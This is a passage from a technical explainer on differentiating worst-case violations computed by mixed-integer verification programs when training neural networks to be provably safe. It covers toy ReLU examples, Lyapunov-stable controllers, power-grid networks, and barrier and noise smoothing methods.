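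The usual convention can hide a useful gradient. If t were the only trainable weight, training would stall at once, and an observer might conclude that the verification program provides no gradient. If w is trainable too, a step of size 0.1 lowers w to 0.95 but leaves t at 0.5, so the peak drops only to 0.475 and the network is still unsafe. With the opposite convention, the same step also lowers t to 0.3, which brings the peak down to 0.285, well below the threshold.

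Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU networks violate the theorem's smoothness condition, but they dismiss the problem because the kinks have measure zero and so "we will never encounter the problematic points". This assumption is reasonable for a local search that stops near a peak, but it is a bad one for an exact maximiser, which returns the peak itself, because peaks in a piecewise linear function form at kinks. In the tent network, the worst input is on a ReLU boundary for every w between 0 and 2 and every t between 0 and 1.

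The same thing happens when maximising the output of trained networks. In *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call a unit that receives exactly zero "binding", and note that an input with a binding unit belongs to several linear regions, which are sets of inputs that share one activation pattern. Unless the output is constant in a region, the best input there must lie on the region's edge. They describe an earlier algorithm that solves a linear program for the best input in one region and then moves slightly past it, so that the new input doesn't lie in several regions. This is sensible when searching for inputs, but for training it only replaces one wrong derivative with another. The derivative of the output with respect to t is 0 at x = 0.49 and 2 at x = 0.51.

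Pauwels (2021) deals with this case in *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems*, using the example −|p − q|, where p is the parameter and q is the variable to maximise over. The maximum is always 0, reached at q = p, so its true derivative is 0. But if q is held fixed at its best value for a given p, the function has a kink at that p, and the envelope formula allows any number from −1 to 1.

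The repair is to differentiate with respect to the parameters and the maximised variable together. At a kink there are several such joint gradients, one from each side, and any weighted average of them is a candidate. Pauwels keeps only the averages whose component in the maximised variable is zero. In the tent network, the derivatives with respect to (w, t, x) are

- (0.5, 0, 1) just below x = t;
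- (0.5, 2, −1) just above it.

An equal mix of the two is (0.5, 1, 0). The last component is zero, and the first two equal the derivatives of the violation in the table. For other values of w, the second vector's share in the right mix is w/2, which makes the derivative with respect to t equal to w.

Pauwels proves that this recipe returns the ordinary gradient for all parameters outside a negligible set. His proof covers a large class of functions, including piecewise polynomials, and so applies to ReLU networks, whose outputs are piecewise polynomial in their weights and inputs. The theorem concerns maximisation over the whole space, but it still applies to the tent network because the output outside the interval never exceeds the peak inside it. For other networks, a steep enough penalty on leaving the input set makes the maximum over the whole space equal the maximum over that set.

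He also analyses training that repeatedly solves the inner maximisation exactly and takes a descent step using the corrected gradient, with step sizes that shrink to zero but add up to infinity. If the weights stay bounded, the optimal value converges and the weights approach points that satisfy a first-order condition for a minimum. Such a point need not be a global minimum, so the result does not guarantee that the violation falls below zero.

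The formula in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* gives the same derivative more directly. It keeps the solver's active constraints as equations, and because x = t is one of them, the derivative with respect to t is again 1. It does not matter here whether the solver reports δ2 as 0 or 1, because both values lead to w·t − 0.4.

### Two worst inputs at once

When two inputs tie for worst, the violation has a kink. In the tent network this happens at w = 2, where the output is level from x = 0.5 to x = 1. The derivative in w is 0.5 at one end and 1 at the other. Raising w by 0.1 raises the violation by 0.1, but lowering w by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.05, because the end with the smaller derivative is then the worst input. Either derivative would work for training, since both have the right sign.

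Opposed gradients cause more trouble. Take another small network,

y = u·|x| + 2·v·x,

with x between −1 and 1 (two ReLUs can compute |x|). Its largest output is u + 2·|v|. At u = 1 and v = 0 the largest output is 1, and the inputs −1 and 1 tie. The gradient in (u, v) is (1, 2) at x = 1 and (1, −2) at x = −1. A step of size 0.1 against the first gradient gives u = 0.9 and v = −0.2. The output at x = 1 drops to 0.5, but the output at x = −1 rises to 1.3. The step has made the worst case worse.

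Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that stepping against a nonzero gradient at any worst input should lower the maximum, which would rule this out. Their proof shows only that the maximum rises when one steps along the gradient. At a kink, the maximum can also rise when one steps the other way, as it does in the example. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a 2023 paper that makes this objection to adversarial training and proposes an algorithm called Danskin's Descent Direction. The algorithm collects several adversarial examples and looks for the weighted combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. In the small network, the shortest weighted combination of the two gradients is (1, 0). A step of 0.1 against it lowers u to 0.9, leaves v at 0, and lowers the largest output to 0.9.

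Exact ties are rare among weights chosen at random, but training tends to produce them because it lowers the highest peak until another peak is level with it. Even a near tie can make a long step overshoot. At v = 0.01, the only worst input is x = 1 and the gradient (1, 2) is valid, but a step of 0.1 raises the largest output from 1.02 to 1.28, while a step of 0.001 lowers it. This makes training on a worst case difficult and is part of why Pauwels needs shrinking steps, but it is a different problem from a gradient that contains no information.

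### Zeros that belong in the gradient

Some of the violation's derivatives are zero because the weight has no effect on the worst case. Suppose the tent network had a third unit that added s·ReLU(−x) to the output, with s = 0.3. This unit is off at the worst input, x = 0.5, so the derivative with respect to s is zero. This zero is correct because s can rise to 0.5 before the worst case changes.

The input −1 is also unsafe from s = 0.4, but the gradient stays zero until s exceeds 0.5 and −1 becomes the worst input, because the gradient of a maximum reflects only the worst input. Summing the violations over many input sets lets training update more of the weights, as does repeating the verification after each step.

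A zero gradient is also desirable when a network already meets its requirement. If the loss equals the violation when positive and zero otherwise, its gradient is zero once the network is safe, and training can then focus on the prediction loss. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* gets a zero gradient without any cut-off. It requires a certain function of a robot's state to be positive away from the target state and to decrease as the robot moves. The function is constructed to be zero at the target for any weights, so the worst-case violation can never be negative. Once no other state violates the requirement, the maximum is exactly zero and stays there under small changes to the weights. The construction subtracts the network's output at the target, which cancels the output bias, so the rule that the bias's derivative is always 1 does not apply.

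### The smallest unsafe scale

Chung and Kousik instead train on how far the input set must shrink before the network becomes safe on it, or how far a safe set must grow before the network fails. They describe the input set by coefficients, most of which may range from −1 to 1, and change that range to −r to r for a chosen group of them. A MILP then finds r*, the smallest r for which some input in the scaled set has an unsafe output. The network is safe on the original set exactly when r* is above 1, and the loss is 1 − r*.

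For the tent network, the scaled input set is the interval from −r to r. The output first reaches the threshold at x = c/w, so

r* = c/w = 0.4,

and the loss is 0.6. The derivative of r* is −c/w² = −0.4 with respect to w, and 0 with respect to t. So this quantity, too, has a nonzero derivative in one of the weights. It measures how close the nearest unsafe input is to the centre of the set, while the violation measures how bad the worst input is.

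The violation and the smallest unsafe scale, r*, both come from one curve, M(r), the largest output on the interval from −r to r. The violation is M(1) − c, and r* is the first r at which M(r) reaches c. For the tent network, M(r) is w·r up to r = t and stays at w·t after that. Where the curve is level, a small change in its height can move r* a long way, as the next table shows for t = 0.5.

| w | Worst-case violation | Smallest unsafe scale |
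|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.444 |
| 0.81 | 0.005 | 0.494 |
| 0.79 | −0.005 | none |

Once w·t falls below 0.4, no input is unsafe, so the program is infeasible and r* has no finite value. The loss 1 − r* falls only from 0.6 to 0.5 as w·t approaches 0.4, so it barely indicates that the network is about to become safe. In a network with a second unsafe peak starting at x = 0.9, r* would jump from 0.5 to 0.9 when the first peak dropped below the threshold.

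The smallest unsafe scale, r*, responds to t just as the claim about MILPs describes. It stays at 0.4 as t falls from 0.5 to 0.4, after which no scale is unsafe. Lowering t is one of the two ways to make this network safe, but the gradient of r* never indicates that t should be lowered. The violation, by contrast, has derivative 1 in t throughout.

The continuity argument for the violation fails here because the set of permitted points depends on the weights. The program chooses an input and a scale together, subject to the output being unsafe, and the weights determine which inputs satisfy that constraint.

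In some regions, r* is also constant in every weight. If the tent network had an output bias of 0.45, the centre of the input set, x = 0, would itself be unsafe, so r* would be 0. It would still be 0 with a bias of 0.46 or 5. r* would provide no gradient for the networks that most need correcting, although the derivative of their violation with respect to the bias would still be 1.

The choice of what to scale can create a second kind of flat region. In an experiment with a non-convex input set, Chung and Kousik found that scaling all nine continuous coefficients makes the scaled set empty for every r below 1, which gave "bad gradient information", so they scaled five instead. In the exact program, an unsafe network has an unsafe input at r = 1 and there are no inputs below that scale, so r* equals 1 for every unsafe network, however unsafe it is. This explains their observation only in part,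 because they trained on a relaxation of the program, in which the scaled set may not be empty.

### From solutions to values

Chung and Kousik support their claim about the derivatives of r* by citing Hu and colleagues' paper on two-stage ordering. Hu and colleagues distinguish the optimal solution from the optimal value, and their remark that derivatives are "either 0 or non-existent" concerns the solution. Since r*, the smallest unsafe scale, is an optimal value, the citation does not establish the claim.

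Since r is also a variable of the program, r* is part of the solution too. But r is continuous, so it is more like the grain in the shop example than the pallets. In the tent network, the nearest unsafe input is x = 0.4, where the first unit is on and the second is off. A small change in w changes r* without switching either unit.

A more charitable reading starts from the derivatives their chain rule requires, which are those of r* with respect to every entry of the program's constraint matrices and right-hand sides. Some derivatives of this kind do not exist, for optimal values as well as for solutions. The verification program for the violation is an example. When the first unit is on, two of its constraints are h1 ≥ x and h1 ≤ x. If 0.001 is subtracted from the right-hand side of the second constraint alone, no h1 satisfies both. The unit can then no longer be on, so every positive input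 becomes infeasible, and the optimal value falls from 0.1 to −0.4.

No change in the weights has this effect. In the second unit's constraints, t appears on both sides of the corresponding pair and shifts them together, so the derivative with respect to t exists even though those with respect to the separate entries do not. Chung and Kousik's encoding contains similarly fragile equations. For each ReLU, on or off, two coefficients that cannot exceed 1 must add up to exactly 2. But the constants in these equations don't depend on the weights, so training never needs their derivatives.

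They are right that the gradient of r* can vanish or fail to exist, which happens when the centre of the input set is unsafe, when the scaled set is empty below full size, and when a peak drops through the threshold. But this is not a general reason to discard the gradient of an exact program, because r* in the tent network has a nonzero derivative with respect to w until the network becomes safe. It is also a weak objection to differentiating the worst-case violation, which cannot jump and whose derivative with respect to an ordinary output bias is always 1.

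## Has a network been trained with gradients taken through an exact verification program?

Networks have been trained this way at least twice. In 2021 a robotics team trained controllers for a pendulum and two simulated quadrotors by gradient descent on the optimal value of a mixed-integer linear program. A year later two power engineers used a similar method to train networks that predict how much each generator on a grid should produce. Both groups differentiated the worst-case violation with the binary variables held at their optimal values, and the violation fell in both cases.

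### A controller with a proof of stability

In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Hongkai Dai and four colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute, Stanford and MIT wanted to build a network that steers a robot to a target state, and to prove that the robot gets there from every state in some region around the target. Such proofs usually rely on a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. The energy of a marble rolling to rest in a bowl behaves this way. If V loses at least a fixed fraction of its value at each time step, the state must converge to the target.

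A suitable V is hard to guess for a robot under neural control, so the team trained V as a second network alongside the controller. A third network, trained beforehand, predicts the robot's next state from its current state and the control input. All three use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a constant below 1 instead of replacing them with zero. The whole system is therefore piecewise linear, so a MILP can encode it exactly.

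Write x for the present state, x′ for the next state under the controller, x\* for the target and B for a box around it. The verifier solves two programs:

- maximise ε₁·|R(x − x\*)| − V(x) over all x in B;
- maximise V(x′) − V(x) + ε₂·V(x) over all x in B.

Here |·| is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, R is a trainable matrix, and ε₁ and ε₂ are small positive constants. The first optimal value is positive if V does not grow fast enough away from the target. (A MILP cannot express the strict inequality V > 0, so the team requires V to be at least a quantity that is positive everywhere except at the target.) The second is positive if there is a state from which V does not shrink by the fraction ε₂ in one step. Both objectives are zero at the target, so optimal values of zero prove both conditions on the whole box B. A robot that starts in B could still leave it, so the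 guaranteed region is only the largest set of the form V ≤ ρ that fits inside B, which another MILP finds.

### The gradient, step by step

Algorithm 2, one of the team's two training methods, minimises the sum of these two optimal values. It gets the gradient by turning the solved MILP into a system of linear equations. This works as follows on the tent network with w = 1 and t = 0.5.

1. Solve the program. The solver returns x = 0.5, h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0, δ1 = 1 and, say, δ2 = 0.
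2. Fix the binary variables at those values. A linear program in x, h1 and h2 remains.
3. Keep only the constraints that hold with equality. Without duplicates, these are h1 − x = 0, h2 = 0 and h2 − x = −t.
4. Write them as A·s = b, with s = (x, h1, h2) and b = (0, 0, −t). The rows of A are (−1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1). The solution is s = A⁻¹b = (t, t, 0).
5. Substitute it into the objective c·s + d, with c = (0, w, −2) and d = −0.4. The value is w·t − 0.4.
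6. Differentiate. The derivative is t = 0.5 with respect to w, and w = 1 with respect to t.

Both derivatives match the earlier formula for the worst-case violation, including the one for t, which ordinary backpropagation gets wrong. A program can compute them without inverting A by solving Aᵀλ = c for a vector λ. Each entry of λ, which economists call a shadow price, is the rate at which the optimal value changes with the matching entry of b. In the example, λ = (w, w − 2, −w), or (1, −1, −1). Since t appears in b only as −t in the third entry, the derivative with respect to t is (−1)(−1) = 1.

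The paper's condition for a well-defined gradient is that a tiny change in the weights leaves the active constraints and the binary values unchanged. This condition fails at ties, such as the tent network's at w = 2. Algorithm 2 does not treat such points specially and steps along whatever gradient the solver's answer yields.

### Counterexamples against exact gradients

The team's other method, Algorithm 1, is counterexample-guided training, which was already common. It solves the same two programs but never differentiates them. While searching for the worst state, branch and bound finds other states that violate a condition, and Algorithm 1 adds all of them to a training set. It then runs ordinary gradient descent on the violations at the stored states until they vanish or it reaches a limit on passes, and calls the solver again. One round can therefore include many gradient steps, whereas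 Algorithm 2 takes a single step each time it solves the two programs.

These are the average times the two methods needed to reach a verified controller:

| System | Numbers in the state | Algorithm 1 (counterexamples) | Algorithm 2 (exact gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 948.3 s | 1,004.7 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | time-out after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

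On the pendulum, training on counterexamples (Algorithm 1) was about 27 times faster than training with the exact gradient (Algorithm 2), a difference the paper describes as "orders of magnitude". On the largest system, only the exact gradient produced a controller. The team suspects that Algorithm 1 overfits to its stored states. A few states can represent a two-dimensional space well enough, but in twelve dimensions a network can satisfy the conditions at every stored state and still violate them badly elsewhere. The loss curves for the 2D quadrotor fit this explanation, falling steadily under Algorithm 2 but fluctuating wildly under Algorithm 1.

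This is weak evidence for preferring one method over the other, and the team calls the comparison "not yet conclusive". The averages cover ten runs, but only three for the 3D quadrotor, and the team kept the verified boxes small to save time. They also left out two runs of Algorithm 1 on the 2D quadrotor that timed out after six hours. Counting those as six hours each would raise its average to more than an hour, making Algorithm 2 clearly faster in the middle row, where the two are now nearly tied.

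It is much better evidence on whether the gradient is informative. Algorithm 2 would have stayed at its starting weights if the gradient had been zero, but it reached a verified controller on all three systems, including one with twelve state variables.

The proofs are limited because they cover the network that predicts the robot's motion, not the physical equations. For the 3D quadrotor, a more accurate prediction network would have been too large for the MILP solver. When the team simulated the physical equations, V sometimes rose along a trajectory, though the quadrotor always reached its target eventually. In the same kind of test, the 2D controller reached the target from 9,996 of 10,000 random starting states, compared with 8,078 for a standard linear controller.

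### Why one repair can lead to another

In counterexample-guided training, lowering the output at one input can raise it at another, as happened at the inputs 1 and −1 of the network y = u·|x| + 2·v·x, so the method keeps its old counterexamples. For any threshold above zero, a network of this form that is safe at both inputs is safe everywhere between them, because its output is zero at x = 0 and linear on each side. The loop therefore needs at most these two counterexamples.

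The tent network is harder to repair. Suppose only t may change, and each round lowers it just enough to bring the output at every stored counterexample down to the threshold of 0.4. The first counterexample is x = 0.5, and lowering t to 0.45 repairs it but moves the peak to x = 0.45, where the output is 0.45. Repairing that input lowers t to 0.425, and the next repair lowers it to 0.4125. The peak's excess over 0.4 halves in every round but never reaches zero. In practice, a tolerance would stop the loop, since the excess drops below 10⁻⁶ after 17 repairs. Training with a margin would also work, and aiming for 0.39 instead of 0.4 makes the network safe after four repairs.

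*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies when such loops end. In its version, each round finds the weights that do best on a performance measure, such as the ordinary training loss, while meeting the requirement at every stored input. The paper proves that if the loop ends, the final weights are at least locally optimal among all weights that meet the requirement on the entire input set.

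They also prove that the loop ends for models that are linear in the input, provided the verifier always returns the worst input. The worst input of a linear model is a corner of the input set, and there are only finitely many corners to store. A similar argument covers single ReLU and sigmoid units. For networks with an unbounded input set, they construct cases in which the loop never ends.

They leave open the case that matters most in practice, a network on a bounded input set. In that case the worst input can lie anywhere in the set and can move after each repair, as it does in the tent network. The halving example does not settle this case because it changes only one weight, and they ask about repairing all weights together.

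Many verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, and the loop can then fail even for a linear model. Boetius and colleagues use the model θ − x, which must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, so θ has to reach 1. A verifier that returned x = 1 would end the loop after one repair. But if it returns 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10 and so on, all genuine counterexamples but all below 1/2, θ only approaches 1/2 and the model stays unsafe.

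The experiments did not support this worry. On image classifiers and aircraft-control networks, repair with the worst counterexample usually took fewer rounds, but repair with the first counterexample usually took less time overall because each round was faster. A local gradient search was about ten times faster still on the image classifier, and it sometimes found larger violations than the verifier that stopped at the first counterexample. Finding the exact optimum is therefore often not worth the extra time when the verifier is used only to produce training inputs.

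### Power grids

An exact program can also supply a term in an ordinary training loss. Grid operators solve the optimal power flow problem to meet demand at every point of the grid as cheaply as possible within the limits of generators and lines. Neural networks can approximate the answer 100 to 1,000 times faster than a solver, but they may assign a generator more power than it can produce.

In *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) use a training loss that is a weighted sum of the average prediction error and the worst-case violation of generator limits. To find this violation for a trained network, they solve a MILP for the largest amount by which any predicted output breaks a generator's limits, over all demands between 60% and 100% of their nominal level.

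The two engineers found differentiating through the MILP "cumbersome to implement". Instead, they assume that a small change in the weights does not alter which ReLUs are on at the worst case. At each training step they solve the MILP and fix the binary variables at the solution, rather than relaxing them. They then differentiate the optimal value of the remaining linear program using CVXPY, software that can differentiate convex programs.

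The assumption is better justified than the paper's description of it, "seemingly arbitrary but logical", suggests. By the envelope theorem, the linear program with fixed binaries has the same gradient as the MILP wherever both are differentiable, so the procedure computes the MILP's exact gradient there.

Only the last layer's weights receive this gradient. In tests on two grids, the violation's derivatives with respect to those weights were mostly 8 to 10 times larger than for other layers, so Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis left the other layers out to save computation. They do not mention that this also avoids the problem at ReLU boundaries, because last-layer weights, like w in the tent network, do not affect which hidden units are on. Wherever the violation has a gradient, plain backpropagation at the worst input would have given the same gradient for these weights without a differentiable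 linear program.

They tested networks with three hidden layers of 15 units on four grids, using both the full problem (AC) and a linearised version (DC). For comparison they trained a standard network and one with a penalty on violations at the training points. The worst-case violations, in megawatts, were:

| Problem and number of grid nodes | Standard | Penalty at training points | Worst-case training | Reduction from standard |
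|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC, 39 | 741 | 459 | 419 | 43% |
| DC, 57 | 1,708 | 1,230 | 361 | 79% |
| DC, 118 | 2,374 | 2,334 | 1,801 | 24% |
| DC, 162 | 12,202 | 11,418 | 6,985 | 43% |
| AC, 39 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 100% |
| AC, 57 | 13 | 13 | 6 | 54% |
| AC, 118 | 8,679 | 9,069 | 4,659 | 46% |
| AC, 162 | 13,342 | 13,141 | 10,305 | 23% |

The violation fell in every case, and the average prediction error was never higher than the standard network's. The paper's text reports reductions of 30% to 80% for the DC problem and more than 25% for the AC problem, but the smallest reductions in its tables are 24% and 23%, respectively. The improvement over the simple penalty was only 9% on the smallest DC grid.

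The violations shrank, but only one of the eight reached zero, so most of the networks were still unsafe. On the largest AC grid, the remaining violation was 10,305 megawatts, more than the grid's entire maximum load of 7,239 megawatts. So the gradient pointed in the right direction, but following it for 1,000 iterations while training only one layer was usually not enough to eliminate the violation.

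Training took one to two hours, compared with three to five minutes for a standard network. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis therefore tried a faster variant that starts from a trained network and lowers the violation while penalising changes to the weights that matter most for prediction. It took 10 to 15 extra minutes and cut the violation by 20% to 30% on the two largest AC grids. On the 162-node grid, the violation began to rise again after 25 iterations, so they recommend stopping early.

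### What came after

By 2024, three members of the 2021 robotics team had removed the MILP from training. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) search for counterexamples with projected gradient descent and run a complete verifier only after training. They say they avoid MILP solvers because these are slow and require piecewise linear dynamics, which rules out the sines and cosines in a robot's equations of motion.

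Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes linear upper and lower bounds on a network's output over a region. It splits the region wherever the bounds are too loose and processes many pieces at once on a graphics processor. On existing controllers from other researchers, it took 129 seconds for a cart balancing a pole, compared with 448 for a MILP-based verifier, and 217 seconds for a simplified aircraft, compared with 1,935. The MILP-based verifier was slightly faster on the pendulum.

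Yang and colleagues also relaxed the requirement on V. The 2021 programs require V to fall from every state in the box, including states outside the region for which stability is eventually claimed. The new version requires this only where V is below the level ρ. For the 2D quadrotor, the gradient search could always find another counterexample under the old requirement. Training succeeded under the new one, and verification took 1.1 hours. Verification took 8.9 hours for a harder version, in which the controller receives only lidar readings and must estimate the state.

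Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, returned to differentiating a verifier's output, but used an inexact verifier. They divide the box into small regions, compute an upper bound on the violation in each, and train on these bounds, which are differentiable because each step in computing them is. After each pass, they split the regions whose bound is still positive. For the 2D quadrotor, the number of regions grew from about 46,000 to 29 million. Counterexamples can still reappear, since a region verified in an earlier pass may fail verification after further training, and the algorithm then has to split it again.

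The time to verify the 2D quadrotor fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and the region with guaranteed stability became 16 times larger. For the lidar version, the time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours and the region became 164 times larger. The original regions were very small, so even the enlarged ones cover only about 1% of the box in the first case and about 0.1% in the second, going by the volumes in the paper. Power-grid researchers also turned to bounds of this kind in 2025.

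Neither 2024 paper includes Algorithm 2 in its main comparisons, so the newer methods did not beat exact gradients in a direct comparison. The 2021 work also handled a larger system. Its 3D quadrotor has 12 state variables, while the largest system in either 2024 paper has eight. However, the newer proofs cover the actual equations of motion, whereas the 2021 proofs cover a neural network's approximation of them.

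Most later work on stable controllers trains on counterexamples or bounds. In their tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) present these as the two routes to controllers that a verifier can certify. They say that MILP methods scale poorly because these methods make little use of graphics processors. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) relies on counterexamples in its second stage. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) collects counterexamples from both gradient search and an SMT solver, a logic-based tool that can also prove that none exist.

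Some of this work still uses MILPs. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) divide the state space into cells and use a mixed-integer program to compute an upper bound on how much V can rise in one step from each cell. If a cell fails, they add the solver's counterexamples to the training set and train again. Their solver computes an optimal value much like the one that Algorithm 2 differentiates, but they compute the gradient only from the states stored in the training set.

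## How do relaxation and smoothing supply a gradient, and how well has this trained safe networks?

Chung and Kousik borrowed a technique from predict-then-optimise that replaces the exact program with a smoother one and differentiates that instead. The two-item choice shows what each part of the replacement does.

The items are again worth 3 and 2, and x1 and x2 are now shares of them that add up to 1. As before, dropping only the whole-number requirement leaves the solution at the vertex (1, 0) and its derivative at 0. Getting a useful derivative requires moving the solution off the vertex.

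### A logarithmic barrier

Mandi and Guns do this by adding the logarithm of every variable to the objective. The two-item problem becomes: maximise

3·x1 + 2·x2 + μ·(ln x1 + ln x2), where x1 + x2 = 1.

The logarithm falls to minus infinity as a share approaches zero, so the best split always includes some of each item. With μ = 0.1, the best split is about (0.91, 0.09), and the derivative of x1 with respect to the payoff difference is now about 0.08. If the payoffs tie, x1 is 0.5 and its derivative is 1.25.

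These derivatives come from the optimality conditions, which optimisation researchers call the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions. At the best split, moving a little from one share to the other gains nothing, so both items have the same marginal value y:

c1 + μ/x1 = y, c2 + μ/x2 = y, x1 + x2 = 1.

These equations hold for any payoffs, so one can differentiate them. Writing a prime for the derivative with respect to c1 gives

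1 − (μ/x1²)·x1′ = y′, −(μ/x2²)·x2′ = y′, x1′ + x2′ = 0.

Solving this linear system for x1′, x2′ and y′ gives x1′ = 1/(μ/x1² + μ/x2²), which is 0.08 at the payoffs (3, 2). Without the barrier, μ is 0 and the first two equations become the contradictory 1 = y′ and 0 = y′. Mandi and Guns explain more generally that the method needs the second derivative of the objective, which is zero for a linear objective.

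The barrier weight μ controls a trade-off:

| μ | x1 at payoffs (3, 2) | Derivative there | Derivative at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 12.5 |

A small μ keeps the split close to the true solution, but as μ shrinks, the split approaches a step function, and its derivative becomes smaller away from the tie and larger at it. A large μ gives a steadier derivative, but of a less accurate solution.

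Even the weak derivative at μ = 0.1 is enough to fix the prediction problem on which ordinary gradient descent stalled. The model predicted that the first item is worth u = 3, but it is really worth 1 and the other item is worth 2. If the relaxed split replaces the solver's choice, the regret equals x1, and its derivative with respect to u is 0.08 instead of 0. Six gradient steps with a learning rate of 1 lower u to 1.98, and the solver then picks the right item. Most of the decrease happens in the last steps, as u approaches 2, where the items tie.

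Interior-point solvers, a standard way to solve linear programs, use this barrier. They solve a series of barrier problems with smaller and smaller μ until the solution is almost at the vertex. Mandi and Guns stop the series early, at a chosen cut-off, and differentiate the solution at that point.

An older alternative subtracts a multiple of the squared variables from the objective instead of adding logarithms. For the two items, with a multiplier of 0.1, the best split is x1 = 0.5 + 2.5·(c1 − c2) when this lies between 0 and 1. Once the payoffs differ by more than 0.2, the solution is again at a vertex and its derivative is 0, which never happens with the logarithms.

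Mandi and Guns compared the two on a scheduling task, in which a model predicts electricity prices and a solver plans jobs to minimise the energy bill. They also tried differentiating a larger set of equations, the homogeneous self-dual form, which interior-point solvers often prefer because it always has a solution. The regret on test days was:

| Smoothing term and equations differentiated | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.001 | Weight 10⁻¹⁰ |
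|---|---|---|---|
| Squared term, KKT | 15,744 | 174,717 | 209,595 |
| Logarithm, KKT | 14,365 | 14,958 | 21,258 |
| Logarithm, self-dual form | 10,774 | 14,620 | 21,594 |

A model trained only to predict prices accurately had a regret of 13,322, and only one of the nine variants beat it. Smoothing supplies a gradient, but how useful that gradient is depends on how the smoothing is done. Mandi and Guns attribute the poor results at tiny weights to numerical problems. In the two-item example, the derivative itself shrinks with the weight, which suggests another contributing cause.

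Hu and colleagues extended the method to parameters in the constraints and gave formulas for the derivative of the solution with respect to every entry of the constraint matrix and right-hand side. On a ten-item knapsack problem with a low penalty for late changes, training through the plain linear relaxation gave a post-hoc regret of 7.70. Adding a squared term lowered it to 1.27, and adding a logarithm instead lowered it to 1.26. The two kinds of smoothing performed almost equally here, although the logarithm's lead grew somewhat at higher penalties. The researchers' gradient calculation was also faster than the general-purpose software they tested against.

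### Noise and interpolation

Another way to smooth a solver is to randomise its input while leaving the integer program unchanged. In *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020) add random noise to the objective and average the resulting solutions. They describe the averaged solver as differentiable and "never locally constant", and the method works with any existing solver.

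If independent standard normal noise is added to the payoffs (3, 2), the first item wins 76% of the time, so the average solution is (0.76, 0.24). Raising the first payoff makes it win slightly more often, and the derivative is 0.22. To compute this derivative one does not have to differentiate the solver at all. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) gives the formula. For noise d with density proportional to exp(−ν(d)), one averages the product of the solver's answer and the gradient of ν at d. For standard normal noise that gradient is d itself. So one solves the program for many noise draws, multiplies each returned x1 by the noise added to c1, and takes the mean. Draws that favour the first item have positive noise on c1 more often than not, which makes the mean positive. (If the noise is scaled by some factor, one also divides by that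 factor.)

The size of the noise plays the same role as μ. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the first item would lose less than once in a trillion draws. The derivative would still be positive, but we could not detect it with any practical number of draws.

The method of Vlastelica and colleagues needs only two solver calls. It solves the program, shifts the objective in the direction that would reduce the loss, and solves it again. The first solution minus the second, divided by the size of the shift, serves as the gradient. In the prediction example, the derivative of the regret with respect to the solution is (−1, −2), so a shift of size 2 changes the payoffs from (3, 2) to (5, 6), and the solver returns the second item. The gradient with respect to the payoffs is ((1, 0) − (0, 1))/2 = (0.5, −0.5), and a descent step lowers u as it should. The shift has to be large enough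 to change the solution. With a shift of size 0.5, the payoffs become (3.5, 3), the solver returns the first item again, and the gradient is zero.

### What the 2026 critique refutes

Sornwanee's *Differentiable Integer Programming is not Differentiable* criticizes the gradient formula of Geng and colleagues, which averages the slopes of single random draws and so misses the jumps. Despite its broad title, the paper does not argue that all of these methods are unsound.

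Sornwanee analyses a program with one binary variable x and a constraint that only 0 satisfies, such as x ≤ 0.95. By Sornwanee's formula, the smooth penalty that Geng and colleagues meant to minimise is lowest when x has a probability of about 0.67 of being 1, which breaks the constraint. Their incorrect gradient happens to push this probability towards 0, which is the right answer, and Sornwanee suggests that this may explain why the method performed well in practice. The method cannot be defended this way with two variables, because its updates are then generally not the gradient of any continuous loss. Sornwanee found the same error in DEFT, a later paper that adopted the method to generate tests automatically.

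None of this affects the barrier method, which involves no random draws, or the noise method, which averages the solver's answers instead of their derivatives. The critique also doesn't cover gradients of optimal values.

### Smoothing a worst case

The barrier, the noise and the second solver call all address the case where the loss depends on the solution and the solution does not respond to small changes. The worst-case violation is an optimal value, so it generally does not have this problem. In the two-item example, adding the barrier with μ = 0.1 replaces the correct gradient of the optimal value, (1, 0), with an approximate one, (0.91, 0.09).

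Smoothing can still help at a tie, where the optimal value has a kink. Each tied input already supplies a gradient there, but a step against it can overshoot. The network y = u·|x| + 2·v·x had two equally bad inputs at u = 1 and v = 0, with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), and a step against either one made the worst case worse. With independent noise added to the outputs at the two inputs, each is the worst half of the time, so the average gradient is (1, 0), and a step against it lowers both outputs.

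### From sets to a surrogate loss

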